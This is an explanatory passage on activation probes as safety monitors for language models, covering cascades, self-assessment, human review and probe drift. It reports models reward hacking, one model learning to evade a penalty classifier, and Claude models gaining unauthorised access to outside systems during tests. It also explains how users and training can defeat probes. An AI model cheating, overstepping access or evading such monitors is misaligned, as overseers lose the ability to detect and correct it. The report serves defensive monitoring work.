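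The same confusion could explain some of the very low AUROCs on other lies, though Jayabahu did not test those. The experiment is also much simpler than real deception, because the prompt stated the number and the second probe may just have read a copy of it.

The evidence suggests that activations often contain information about deception, but that probes trained on convenient examples also pick up other features of those examples. A probe could score highly on familiar data by using either or both. Natarajan and colleagues got AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of their ten data sets by training on part of each, but the training and test parts came from the same kind of scenario. To find out whether a probe detects deception itself, a developer needs to test it on honest and deceptive answers to the same prompts, in situations absent from its training data.

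Even a perfect lie detector would miss misconduct that involves no lie. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that probes detected a lying model 96% to 100% of the time, but missed a "fanatic", a model trained to treat its harmful behaviour as right. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) raises the similar possibility that a model could mislead people by switching to a character that does not know the truth.

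### Actions the results could support

Current results are good enough for a flag to trigger a second check that takes little computation, provided the developer has tested the probe on the same model and the same kind of misconduct. Reward hacking is the best candidate, because software can run hidden tests or look for changes to the test files. An agent's report is also fairly easy to compare with its record of actions. In both cases a false flag wastes some computation, and the second check does not depend on a theory of what the model believes.

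A developer could also lower the reward for flagged attempts during training. Jiang and colleagues used strong penalties based on activation scores to reduce the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%. When the penalty came from a classifier of word patterns instead, the model learned to evade it, and the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14. A developer who uses a penalty therefore needs a separate detector to check whether the model has stopped cheating or only made its cheating look different.

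Blocking replies or stopping agents for suspected deception is much harder to justify. If deception is rare, nearly all the flags would be wrong, and acting on them would often interrupt fiction and role-play. An exception might be a narrow task where the agent often makes false reports and the software can prompt it to check its work.

It would also be unsafe to give a model more freedom because a probe detects nothing. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes lie detection as an added layer of safety but calls it risky to deploy an untrusted model and rely on that layer alone. Most published tests also use open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

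A cluster of flags could justify a closer investigation, but neither the flags nor their absence should decide whether a model is released. Smith and colleagues argue that developers need evidence that a detector works on strategic deception before taking costly steps such as pausing deployment. No developer can yet provide that evidence, because there is no test set of cases that researchers confidently agree are strategic deception.

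## Combining a probe with other checks

After a positive HIV screening test, laboratories run a follow-up test and normally diagnose HIV only if that is positive too. Suppose a health service screens a million people, 1,000 of whom have HIV. The error rates here are illustrative. The screening test has a recall of 99.8% and an FPR of 0.2%, so it flags 998 infected people and 1,998 uninfected ones, and only a third of its flags are correct. Among the people flagged, the follow-up test is positive for 99% of those who are infected and 0.5% of those who are not. That leaves 988 correct diagnoses and about 10 wrong ones, a PPV of 99%.

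The follow-up test also misses ten infected people whom the screening test caught. Requiring two positives lowers recall as well as the FPR, because an infected person has two chances to be missed. In the standard US procedure, the screening test detects antibodies and a protein from the virus, while the follow-up detects only antibodies. Someone infected a few weeks ago may have the protein but too few antibodies to test positive the second time. When the two results disagree, laboratories test for the virus's genetic material, which recovers most of these cases.

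A probe can serve as the screening test in a cascade. The developer runs a slower, more accurate check on each exchange the probe flags, and blocks the reply only if that check confirms the flag.

### The arithmetic of two positives

The error rates of a cascade are products:

combined recall = probe's recall × second check's recall on the harmful cases the probe flags

combined FPR = probe's FPR × second check's FPR on the harmless cases the probe flags

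In the earlier example, 100 of the million daily exchanges are harmful. A probe with a recall of 95% and an FPR of 5% escalates 95 harmful exchanges and 49,995 harmless ones. Its PPV is 0.2%, far too low for it to serve as a gate on its own. If the second check confirms 90% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 0.2% of the harmless ones, about 86 true flags and 100 false ones remain, and the PPV rises to 46%.

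The combined FPR is 5% × 0.2%, or 0.01%, far below the rate of either check alone. If the second check worked alone and had the same error rates on all traffic, it would produce 90 true flags and about 2,000 false ones, a PPV of 4.3%. It would also have to process a million exchanges a day instead of 50,000.

The combined recall is 85.5%. The second check cannot recover the five harmful exchanges that the probe misses, so the cascade's recall cannot exceed the probe's, and the probe's threshold should be low. Anthropic explains that a false flag at the first stage leads to another check rather than a refusal, so it does not frustrate the user. A low threshold does require more computation, which grows with the share of traffic that the probe escalates.

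### Errors that fall on the same cases

The 0.2% in this calculation is the second check's FPR on the harmless exchanges that the probe escalates, which are not typical. For example, a probe for cyberattacks escalates harmless questions about penetration testing. Exchanges that the probe misclassifies are likely to be hard for the second check to classify too.

The table shows what happens as the second check's FPR on escalated exchanges rises, while the number of true flags stays at about 86.

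| Second check's FPR on escalated exchanges | False flags a day | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 100 | 46% |
| 1% | 500 | 15% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 4% | 2,000 | 4% |

A developer who tested the second check on a random sample of harmless traffic could measure an FPR of 0.2% in all four cases. If the check's FPR on escalated exchanges is 2%, for example, those exchanges contribute 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate, because they are 5% of harmless traffic, and the remaining 95% contributes the other 0.1 points. If it is 4%, the probe also flags every harmless exchange that the second check would flag, so adding the probe saves computation but doesn't prevent any of the second check's false flags.

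Overlap matters much less for harmful exchanges. If the probe catches 95 of the 100 and the second check would catch 90, both will catch between 85 and 90, whereas the number of false flags they share can be anything from zero to 2,000. Multiplying separately measured recalls therefore gives a fair estimate of the combined recall, but doing the same with FPRs can be wrong by a factor of 20.

The developer therefore has to measure the errors jointly, by running both checks on the same cases. Measuring the PPV is fairly easy, because reviewers can read every exchange that both checks flag, about 185 a day in the best case, and count how many are harmful. To measure recall, the developer can plant known harmful exchanges in the traffic and count how many both checks flag.

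### Anthropic's probe and classifier

The best-documented cascade of this kind is Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described in January 2026. It guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores each exchange while the model writes its reply, and sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Both the probe and the classifier assess the prompt and reply together, whereas the Gemini cascade monitors only the user's input, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*.

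Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would escalate about 55,000 and the system would refuse 500, so more than 99% of the escalated exchanges would go through.

Even if all 500 refusals in the million exchanges were wrong, the FPR would be only about 0.05%. But the number of refusals doesn't measure recall. A program that refused one exchange in 2,000 at random would have the same refusal rate, and if 100 of the million exchanges were harmful, the 500 refusals could include all of them or none.

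To find out how much harm the system misses, Anthropic paid red-teamers to try to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions and the answers were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's, as scored by a rubric. The table compares the probe-based system with three that Anthropic tested earlier.

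| System | Computation, relative to the oldest | Refusals on production traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

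The clearest result is that a probe saves computation. In the cascade without a probe, the small classifier had to run on every input and used about 77% of the total compute. A probe does the same job with almost none.

The evidence for better protection is weaker. At the rate measured for the cascade without a probe, 198,000 attempts would turn up an average of 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would turn up one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but they aren't, because one person may spend days refining an idea. The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments along the way. The result is compatible with either a real improvement or no improvement.

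One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is a measure of how hard it is to find an attack that works broadly, which is arguably what matters most for weapons of mass destruction. It doesn't mean that the system catches 99.9995% of harmful exchanges, because many attempts would have failed without any classifier, and an attack that extracted answers to only one or two questions doesn't count as a vulnerability. The figure therefore can't be used in the formula for PPV.

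The system with a probe had a refusal rate of 0.05%, compared with 0.073% for the retested version of the older design. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues emphasise the larger fall from 0.38%, but that figure comes from the original 2025 system. The other two systems without a probe had lower refusal rates than the system with one. The probe, used alone, also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

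#### Why the probe and the classifier work well together

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers, the best probe let roughly 1.4% of attacks succeed and did nearly as well as the Haiku classifier. Averaging the two scores worked substantially better than using either alone. Averaging the Haiku classifier's score with a smaller classifier's score helped much less.

The likely reason is that the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ranked the recorded attacks by each detector's score and compared the rankings. The two classifiers' rankings were more similar to each other than the probe's was to the Haiku classifier's, even though all three detectors learned from similar data. The probe uses the activations of the model under attack, while both classifiers process the text with models of their own.

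The comparison used jailbreak attempts, so it provides little evidence about whether the probe and the classifier raise false alarms on the same harmless exchanges. The 0.05% refusal rate is better evidence because it comes from both detectors working together on real traffic. The researchers also chose the weights for each average that worked best on the test data, which makes the averages look somewhat better than they would on new attacks.

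The finished system keeps this averaging and doesn't strictly require two positives. For an escalated exchange, it computes

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

where both scores are the sums that go into the sigmoid function. Suppose the probe gives 4, which corresponds to 98%, and the classifier gives −2, or 12%. The final score is 1.3, or 79%. If the threshold for refusal were 50%, the system would refuse this exchange, although the classifier on its own would have passed it. Averaging preserves some of the recall that a strict rule would lose, since one confident detector can outvote a doubtful one. It also means that the formulas for two positives do not apply, and that the developer has to measure the error rates of the final score directly.

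### Which exchanges to escalate

A cascade can also escalate the cases where the probe is least certain. McKenzie and colleagues tested this approach for detecting high-stakes conversations. At an FPR of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of them and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. They concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false flags directly affect users. The probes caught far more at FPRs of 20% to 40%, and they suggested using them as a first filter. In the running example, though, an FPR of 20% would escalate about 200,000 exchanges a day, so at least a fifth of all exchanges would still need the second check.

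Their cascade ranked all the conversations by probe score, sent those nearest the middle of the ranking to a language model and averaged the two scores. The rest kept the probe's score. For the same amount of computation, the cascade beat either monitor alone. It helped even when the language model was small and did worse than the probe, which again suggests that the two kinds of monitor make different mistakes.

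Escalating the cases in the middle of the probe's ranking would not work on real traffic. Half the conversations in McKenzie and colleagues' test sets were high-stakes, so the boundary between high-stakes and other conversations fell in the middle of the ranking. When one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the middle consists of ordinary harmless exchanges. Out of a million exchanges, escalating the middle 10% would send 100,000 harmless ones to the language model and probably none of the harmful ones. A developer should instead escalate everything above a low threshold, as Anthropic does, or everything between a low threshold and a very high one.

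Some of the improvement is possible without a second monitor. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic conversations. Adding 32 labelled examples from the test setting improved the probe significantly, and with more examples it outperformed a 70-billion-parameter language-model monitor. That comparison used AUROC, so it does not show that the probe would have done better at a low FPR.

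### Longer chains

OpenAI's internal monitoring uses activation probes as "layer 0", followed by three more automated layers before any human response. The system is meant to let people intervene before an incident gets worse.

Recall falls with every layer that can dismiss a case. If four layers each pass on 95% of the real incidents that reach them, and their misses are independent, 81% reach a person. Keeping the total at 90% would require each layer to pass on 97.4%. A long chain is therefore worth the lost recall only if the later layers have better information than the earlier ones. Another classifier run on the same text may repeat an earlier mistake, but an agent that can open files and compare logs may settle questions that no classifier could from the transcript alone.

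Additional checks also take time. A developer can hold an agent's next action until they finish, which slows harmless work, or let the agent continue and risk harm in the meantime. A reasonable compromise is to hold only irreversible actions, such as deleting data or sending messages, while a quick second check runs, and do the slower investigation afterwards.

*Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough* objects that before including a probe in such a system, a developer should show that internal signals provide a safety benefit over simpler monitoring of behaviour. This objection is weaker against a probe used only as a filter, which needs so little compute that this alone justifies using it.

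Combined checks can miss a case that never reaches the first layer. This happened in a large search of Anthropic's records, though that search did not use a probe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had left out, in which the model also turned out to have internet access.

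Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but weak evidence of high recall. A search with 47% recall would find all four about 5% of the time. The people who designed the search also knew beforehand what the four incidents looked like. The omission from the earlier scan is more instructive, because even a more accurate detector would have missed transcripts it never received. A developer should calculate recall over all the traffic it is responsible for, including any that bypasses the probe.

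The incidents happened because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly isolated test environment to the internet. Isolation is still useful alongside monitoring because it limits damage without having to detect anything, and it fails for different reasons. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists isolated environments alongside training, blocking and monitoring for the same purpose.

### Using the model as its own first check

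A model's assessment of its own conversations can now also serve as a first stage that, like a probe, adds very little computation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each reply, the software adds a short hidden instruction, and Claude briefly states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look at the conversation. This takes little extra computation because the software reuses the intermediate results it kept when the model processed the conversation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 puts the extra computation at under 2% (*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户*, 2026).

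On Claude Fable 5, at a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes, so real recall could be higher or lower. Harmful conversations that both miss do not lower the 78%, and conversations that the stronger classifier wrongly flags count as successes if self-assessment flags them too.

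Self-assessment has some advantages over a probe. It gives a reason and a priority rather than a single score. According to 凤凰网, when Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from its training, recall on those categories barely fell. Self-assessment also improves with the underlying model. In a comparison of four model sizes at the same FPR, recall rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, so a developer with a small model would get little from it.

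The main disadvantage of using self-assessment in a gate is that it starts only when the reply is complete, while a probe can stop a reply halfway through. When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because a visible block gives attackers feedback.

O'Shei (2026) warns in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a prompt that has persuaded a model to help with something harmful may also affect the model's judgement of the conversation. A small external classifier understands less, but the prompt has not influenced it in the same way. O'Shei expects companies to pair self-assessment with fixed controls that do not depend on a model's judgement. A probe is somewhere between self-assessment and an external classifier, since it has its own weights but takes its input from the model under attack. The lower correlation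 in Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' tests was between a probe and an external classifier, so a developer who pairs a probe with self-assessment can't assume that the two checks' errors will differ as much.

Anthropic uses self-assessment mainly to find patterns. 凤凰网 reports that the company groups each day's flags by organisation and refers organisations with repeated high-priority flags to its safety team. One customer was responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

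Recall per exchange hardly matters for misuse on that scale. Even a check that caught a random 16% of harmful exchanges would have flagged about 16,000 of the 100,000. But false flags add up too. At an FPR of 1%, an organisation with 10,000 harmless exchanges a day would get about 100 false flags daily, so the safety team has to look at the share of exchanges flagged and the severity of the flags, not just their number. This method is also of little use against someone who needs only one harmful answer.

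### Human review is also a test

Human reviewers also miss harmful cases and mistake harmless ones for harmful, and their error rates depend on what the earlier checks send them. Yet developers often treat reviewers' decisions as ground truth when measuring everything else.

At five minutes a case, one reviewer can read 96 cases in an eight-hour day. The better version of the cascade in the running example produces about 185 flags a day, enough work for two people. The version with a PPV of 8% produces about 1,085. Two reviewers can read only 192 of these, and if they pick at random, they will see about 15 of the 86 harmful exchanges. Sorting the queue by score helps only if harmful exchanges score higher than the harmless ones that both checks flagged.

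More staff would solve only part of the problem, because people pay less attention when most alarms are false, an effect known as alert fatigue. Alert fatigue may explain why the testers in Anthropic's study of permission requests refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, because they tend to give up the search sooner when they seldom find anything. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported an experiment in which volunteers searched cluttered images for tools, a task like screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

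These three conditions are close to what reviewers would see in three versions of the running example. The table applies the experiment's miss rates to those versions. The first row shows a probe used alone, with 95% recall and a 1% FPR.

| What reviewers receive | Flags a day | Share harmful | Harmful exchanges among them | Miss rate | Harmful exchanges found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags from the probe alone | 10,094 | 0.9% | 95 | 30% | 67 |
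| Flags from the cascade with a PPV of 8% | 1,085 | 8% | 86 | 16% | 72 |
| Flags from the cascade with a PPV of 46% | 185 | 46% | 86 | 7% | 80 |

The probe alone sends reviewers the largest number of harmful exchanges, but they find the fewest. Adding a second check removes nine or ten harmful exchanges from the queue, yet reviewers find more overall because real cases are common in what they read. The exact numbers mean little because reading a conversation differs from searching an image, but the direction of the effect is plausible. A developer can measure its size by planting known harmful exchanges in the queue.

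Planted cases also keep reviewers alert by making harmful exchanges less rare, but they cost more than an automated second check. Raising the harmful share of the probe's 10,094 flags to 10% would take about 1,000 planted exchanges a day and ten or eleven extra people to read them.

The five-minute estimate is far too low for long agent sessions. At an ordinary reading speed, a person would need about 50 hours to read a single transcript of a million tokens. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, into a hack carried out by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments. METR's small team used AI models to do much of the reading and spent roughly $400,000 on them.

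Hall and Thompson report that the investigators ended up unsure how far they could trust the AI's account. A reviewer who reads only a model's summary of a session has the same problem, because they can't catch anything the summary leaves out. For long sessions, the developer should therefore give reviewers the passages that triggered the flags and the agent's recorded actions, and have them read some complete sessions to check the summaries.

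Reviewers can also audit the probe. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* says that the company queues human reviews both to decide borderline cases and to audit its automated systems. Both jobs draw on the same reviewer hours, so a long queue of flags leaves less time to check what the probe missed.

Human review can make severe actions defensible if reviewers have enough time for each case. Suppose reviewers read the 185 daily flags from the better cascade, find 80 of the 86 harmful exchanges and wrongly confirm 2% of the 100 harmless ones. The PPV rises from 46% to about 98%, with a total recall of 80%. But the probe and the classifier both wrongly flagged these 100 exchanges, and a person would misjudge some of them too. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 10% of them, the PPV would be 89%, and a developer who suspended an account for each confirmed flag would suspend about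 ten innocent customers a day.

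## Keeping a probe accurate after launch

A probe's error rates can change after launch even if nobody changes the probe. Traffic can shift, the developer can update the monitored model, users can learn to avoid flags, and further training can teach the model to lower its probe scores. The table shows which error each cause affects and how much a developer would learn from the number of flags alone.

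| Cause | False positive rate | Recall | What the flag count shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic changes | Up or down | Up or down | A large change in the FPR, but not the reason for it |
| The developer updates the model | Up or down | Usually in the same direction as the FPR | The same |
| Users adapt | Little change | Down | Almost nothing |
| Training rewards low scores | Little change, or down | Down | Often a fall that looks like better behaviour |

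When most flags are false, a drop in recall barely changes the number of flags. In the running example, a probe with 95% recall and a 1% FPR flags about 10,094 exchanges a day. If users adapt and recall halves, the count falls by about 48, which is hard to notice because chance alone typically moves it by about 100 from one day to the next. A doubling of the FPR would be obvious because it would add 9,999 flags a day.

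A loss of recall shows up sooner in the daily flag count when a gate has a high PPV. The cascade with a PPV of 46% produces about 185 flags a day, and halving its recall would remove 43 of them, about three times the usual daily variation. But the developer can't tell from the count whether attackers have learned to evade the gate or have left.

Changes in traffic can make an unchanged probe perform worse. Google's selected probe for Gemini has an overall FPR of 0.76% if 1% of harmless prompts resemble attacks. If a new tool for security engineers raises that share to 5%, the FPR rises to 1.0%, which adds about 2,400 false flags per million exchanges. Recall can fall if harmful requests arrive in a new format, such as very long prompts. If harmful exchanges become ten times rarer, the PPV in the running example falls from 0.94% to about 0.1% even if both error rates hold steady, so a probe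 that met a minimum-PPV requirement at launch can later fail it.

### Probes on updated models

A probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one version of a model. After the model is updated, the same text produces different activations, so the probe can score that text differently.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, froze them and tested them after twelve kinds of update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of 840 tests. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further, did so in 43% to 54% of tests and left about one probe in seven with an AUROC below 0.70. Probes that detect private information were the most fragile, and those that detect refusals were the least. Retraining probes on the new activations recovered a median of 98%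 of the lost AUROC, so the updated models usually still represented the information the probes detect.

After a model update, a probe's threshold can fail even if the probe still ranks prompts almost as well as before. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later version. The FPR at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when they replaced the base version of the open model Mistral-7B with one trained to follow instructions, although the AUROC fell by only 0.006. In the running example, false flags would rise from about 10,100 to about 151,000 a day.

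A shift in the scores can raise the FPR by this much. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so that 1% exceed it. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new mean, and 15% exceed it. The scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, so the AUROC doesn't change. Real updates also change how widely the scores spread. In a planned test of this explanation, the changes in mean and spread together accounted for the change in FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases.

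The one large drop in recall would be harder to recognise as a failure, because users would complain less and a larger share of the flags sent to reviewers would be correct. Between two versions of Mistral's instruction-following model, recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5% and the FPR fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value. In the running example, the probe would miss about 64 harmful exchanges a day instead of 26, but false flags would fall from about 10,000 to 550 and the PPV would rise from 0.7% to 6%.

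How often this happens depends on the update. The rate moved by a factor of two or more in eight of nine tests in Shire and Kim's first group, which mostly compared base models with their instruction-following versions. It moved that much in three of nine tests in the second group, which mostly covered updates to models that already followed instructions. Updating a live chat service is more like the second group, but the researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups. None of the models had more than nine billion parameters.

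In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) also found that rankings hold up well after distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. Distillation rotated the directions that safety probes rely on by 30 to 35 degrees but changed the AUROC by only about 0.01. However, Shire and Kim report that these probes flagged more harmless prompts that sound harmful, which again suggests that thresholds are more fragile than rankings.

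Refitting a probe after the model changes may not fully restore the probe's score. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714. With refitting at each stage, the score still fell to 0.792, so about half the loss remained.

Another approach is to make the probe depend less on the model version. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each case by the angles between its activations and those of a few hundred fixed reference examples. These angles stay the same if an update rotates all the activations together. Probes that used them kept more of their accuracy after fine-tuning than standard probes did. But when probes that predict whether a mathematical answer is correct were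 moved to GPT-OSS-20B, their AUROC was 0.52, close to guessing, while probes trained on that model reached about 0.79. The method may reduce the need for retraining, but the developer still has to test the probe on each new model.

### Users who adapt

Medical screening usually has an advantage that safety probes lack, because tumours do not adapt to screening, although infections occasionally do. In 2006, the Swedish county of Halland recorded an unexpected fall of about a quarter in chlamydia diagnoses. Some of the fall was due to missed cases, because a variant had spread that lacked the stretch of DNA targeted by two common tests.

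Drug testing in sport is a closer comparison, because athletes know about the tests and can plan around them. In 2003, US anti-doping officials received a syringe containing THG, a steroid that existing tests did not detect. After a laboratory developed a test for it, retesting found the drug in stored samples that had earlier passed. An AI developer that keeps old exchanges, where its privacy rules allow, can likewise rescore them with a new probe to find what the old one missed.

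*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this behaviour as a game between two players, called Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant then changes its input to get a better result if the gain outweighs the effort or expense of the change. In the paper's example, a school admits pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, which correlates with success, and parents respond by buying books that nobody reads.

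To apply the model to a probe, let v be what an answer is worth to an attacker, and let k be the cost of lowering a request's score by one point. If the threshold is T, an attacker whose request scores s above it will reword the request when:

k × (s − T) < v

Every harmful request that scores less than v / k above the threshold therefore gets through. If T is 3 and v / k is 2, the probe catches only requests that originally scored 5 or more. The developer can lower the threshold to 1, which again stops requests that originally scored 3 or more. But the lower threshold also flags harmless requests that score between 1 and 3, from users who don't know they need to reword anything.

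The probe is more robust when k is high. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. Removing a link to malware defeats the purpose of a spammer's message. Similarly, a probe is harder to evade if it responds to the essential content of a harmful request rather than to its tone or format.

Secrecy helps only for a time. Hardt and colleagues point out that details leak and that outsiders can learn about a classifier from its decisions. They also proved that, for general cost functions, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to finding a classifier that is only better than its close alternatives.

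Determined users can defeat current probes, as can models trained to lower the probes' scores. Kramár and colleagues say their own techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Repeated attempts

Even a low miss rate gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If a probe misses 5% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is 64.2%, by the same formula used for false flags in a session.

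Suspending the account at the first flag cuts the attacker's chance of success to 5%, because the first attempt has to get through. If the developer waits for a third flag, the chance is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, but far fewer innocent customers are suspended. In the earlier example, waiting cut the share suspended each month from 39% to about 1.4%. Either rule works only if accounts are hard to replace, because an attacker who makes one attempt from each of 20 accounts again has a 64.2% chance of success.

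None of these figures hold once someone finds a wording that gets past the probe every time, because anyone who copies it succeeds at the first attempt, before any flag can lead to a suspension. If half of the 100 daily harmful exchanges use such a wording, recall falls from 95% to 47.5%, but the daily flag count barely changes and the probe still catches 95% of the harmful exchanges in the developer's test set.

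A probe's recall on a fixed test set is an upper estimate of its recall against people who adapt, because they can still send the same requests as everyone else and having other options can only help them. This assumes that the test set resembles what people would send without adapting. A set containing only unusually difficult attacks could give a lower figure than real traffic.

### Training that rewards low scores

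A developer puts training pressure on a probe by using its scores to decide what the model learns. The pressure can be direct, as when the developer penalizes flagged outputs, or indirect, as when the developer trains several versions and keeps the one with the fewest flags.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares training with a fixed probe to training with one that is updated throughout. With the fixed probe, the model learned to satisfy the probe while keeping much of its harmful behaviour. With the updated probe, harmful behaviour fell substantially, and a newly fitted probe could still detect harmfulness about as well as before. This is good evidence against banning all training with probes, although the largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters.

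In either case, as with penalties for reward hacking, the developer needs a separate detector to evaluate the result. The developer should not use that detector in training or in choosing between versions, and needs labelled examples of the behaviour to check the detector.

### An upkeep routine

The developer should retest the probe at every model update, before the gate acts on the new scores. Changes to the template that surrounds a user's text and to the settings for long inputs should count as updates, because some of the largest shifts in Shire and Kim's tests came with such changes.

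The quickest check is to run stored harmless prompts through the new model and count how many score above the old threshold. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, this check identified about 94% of the cases where the false positive rate had changed by at least a factor of two, while a check based on AUROC identified 2%. Setting a new threshold from 1,000 stored prompts then brought the average false positive rate to within 2% of its target, without new labels.

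Resetting the threshold does not restore recall. After the update that raised the FPR to 15%, a new threshold left recall at 35%, down from 40% before the update. The developer therefore also needs stored harmful prompts to measure recall, and has to repair or retrain the probe if recall is too low. Duan's repair maps the new activations back to the old ones, and it succeeded in all 111 cases that needed it, judged by AUROC. In Shire and Kim's tests, similar maps often left the FPR off by more than a factor of 1.5, so the developer needs to check the threshold after this repair too.

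The stored prompts must come from the same kind of traffic as the original ones, and the developer must protect them from tampering. Ten high-scoring harmful prompts among the 1,000 raised the new threshold so much that recall fell below 2%.

Frequent updates also require larger samples. Gao notes that certifying a threshold once does not cover a series of later deployments. If the developer certifies twelve thresholds a year at 95% confidence each, and the errors are independent, the chance that all twelve meet the requirement could be as low as 54%. To be 95% confident about the whole year, the developer can divide the 5% allowed chance of error by twelve. For an FPR of 0.1%, this raises the minimum sample from 2,995 harmless cases to 5,478.

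Between updates, planted positives are the best way to watch recall. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using threat image projection. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain that software adds pre-recorded X-ray images of items such as guns and bombs to images of passengers' bags. Many countries require threat image projection, and it also helps identify screeners who miss too many threats. But some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective.

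Planted harmful exchanges should pass through the same software as real traffic, so that they also show when the probe has stopped running. They need to cover each category of harm separately. Shire and Kim created altered updates that reduced detection of one category while the overall FPR and AUROC looked normal. Labelled prompts from each category exposed the loss, but such prompts work only while they stay secret.

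A fixed set of planted cases can reveal damage from an update, but not whether users have adapted. The developer should keep adding newly confirmed misuse and new red-team attempts to the set, and report recall on old and new cases separately. If recall holds steady on the old cases but is much lower on the new ones, users have probably adapted.

Random audits of unflagged exchanges can find kinds of misuse that nobody thought to plant, but they are slow. In the running example, reviewers who read 1,000 unflagged exchanges a day would find a harmful one about every 200 days. If recall halved, they would find one about every 19 days. A month without a find is therefore weak evidence that recall is intact, though a single find can be valuable if it reveals a new pattern.

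The developer should also decide before launch what results would make it withdraw the gate, because agreeing on a limit is harder once a product depends on it. Suppose the developer plants 20 harmful exchanges a day, or 140 a week, and sets the limit at 14 misses a week. At 95% recall, the probe misses seven a week on average. It would reach the limit by chance in about 1% of weeks, so the developer would withdraw a probe that still had 95% recall about once every two years. If recall fell to 85%, the probe would reach the limit in about 97% of weeks. At 90%, it would do so in just over half, so detecting smaller losses quickly takes more planted cases.

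Other sensible triggers are an update that nobody has tested the probe on, a flag rate that suddenly doubles or halves, and a confirmed way around the probe that people are sharing.

A developer can keep the probe running after withdrawing the gate. If the false positive rate is too high, the developer can send flagged replies to a second check instead of blocking them. If recall is too low, blocking whatever the probe flags may still do some good, but an agent should no longer be allowed to act just because the probe raised no flag. The agent's riskier actions should then need human approval until the probe passes its original tests again, with recent attacks added.

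## Using probe results to decide whether to release a model

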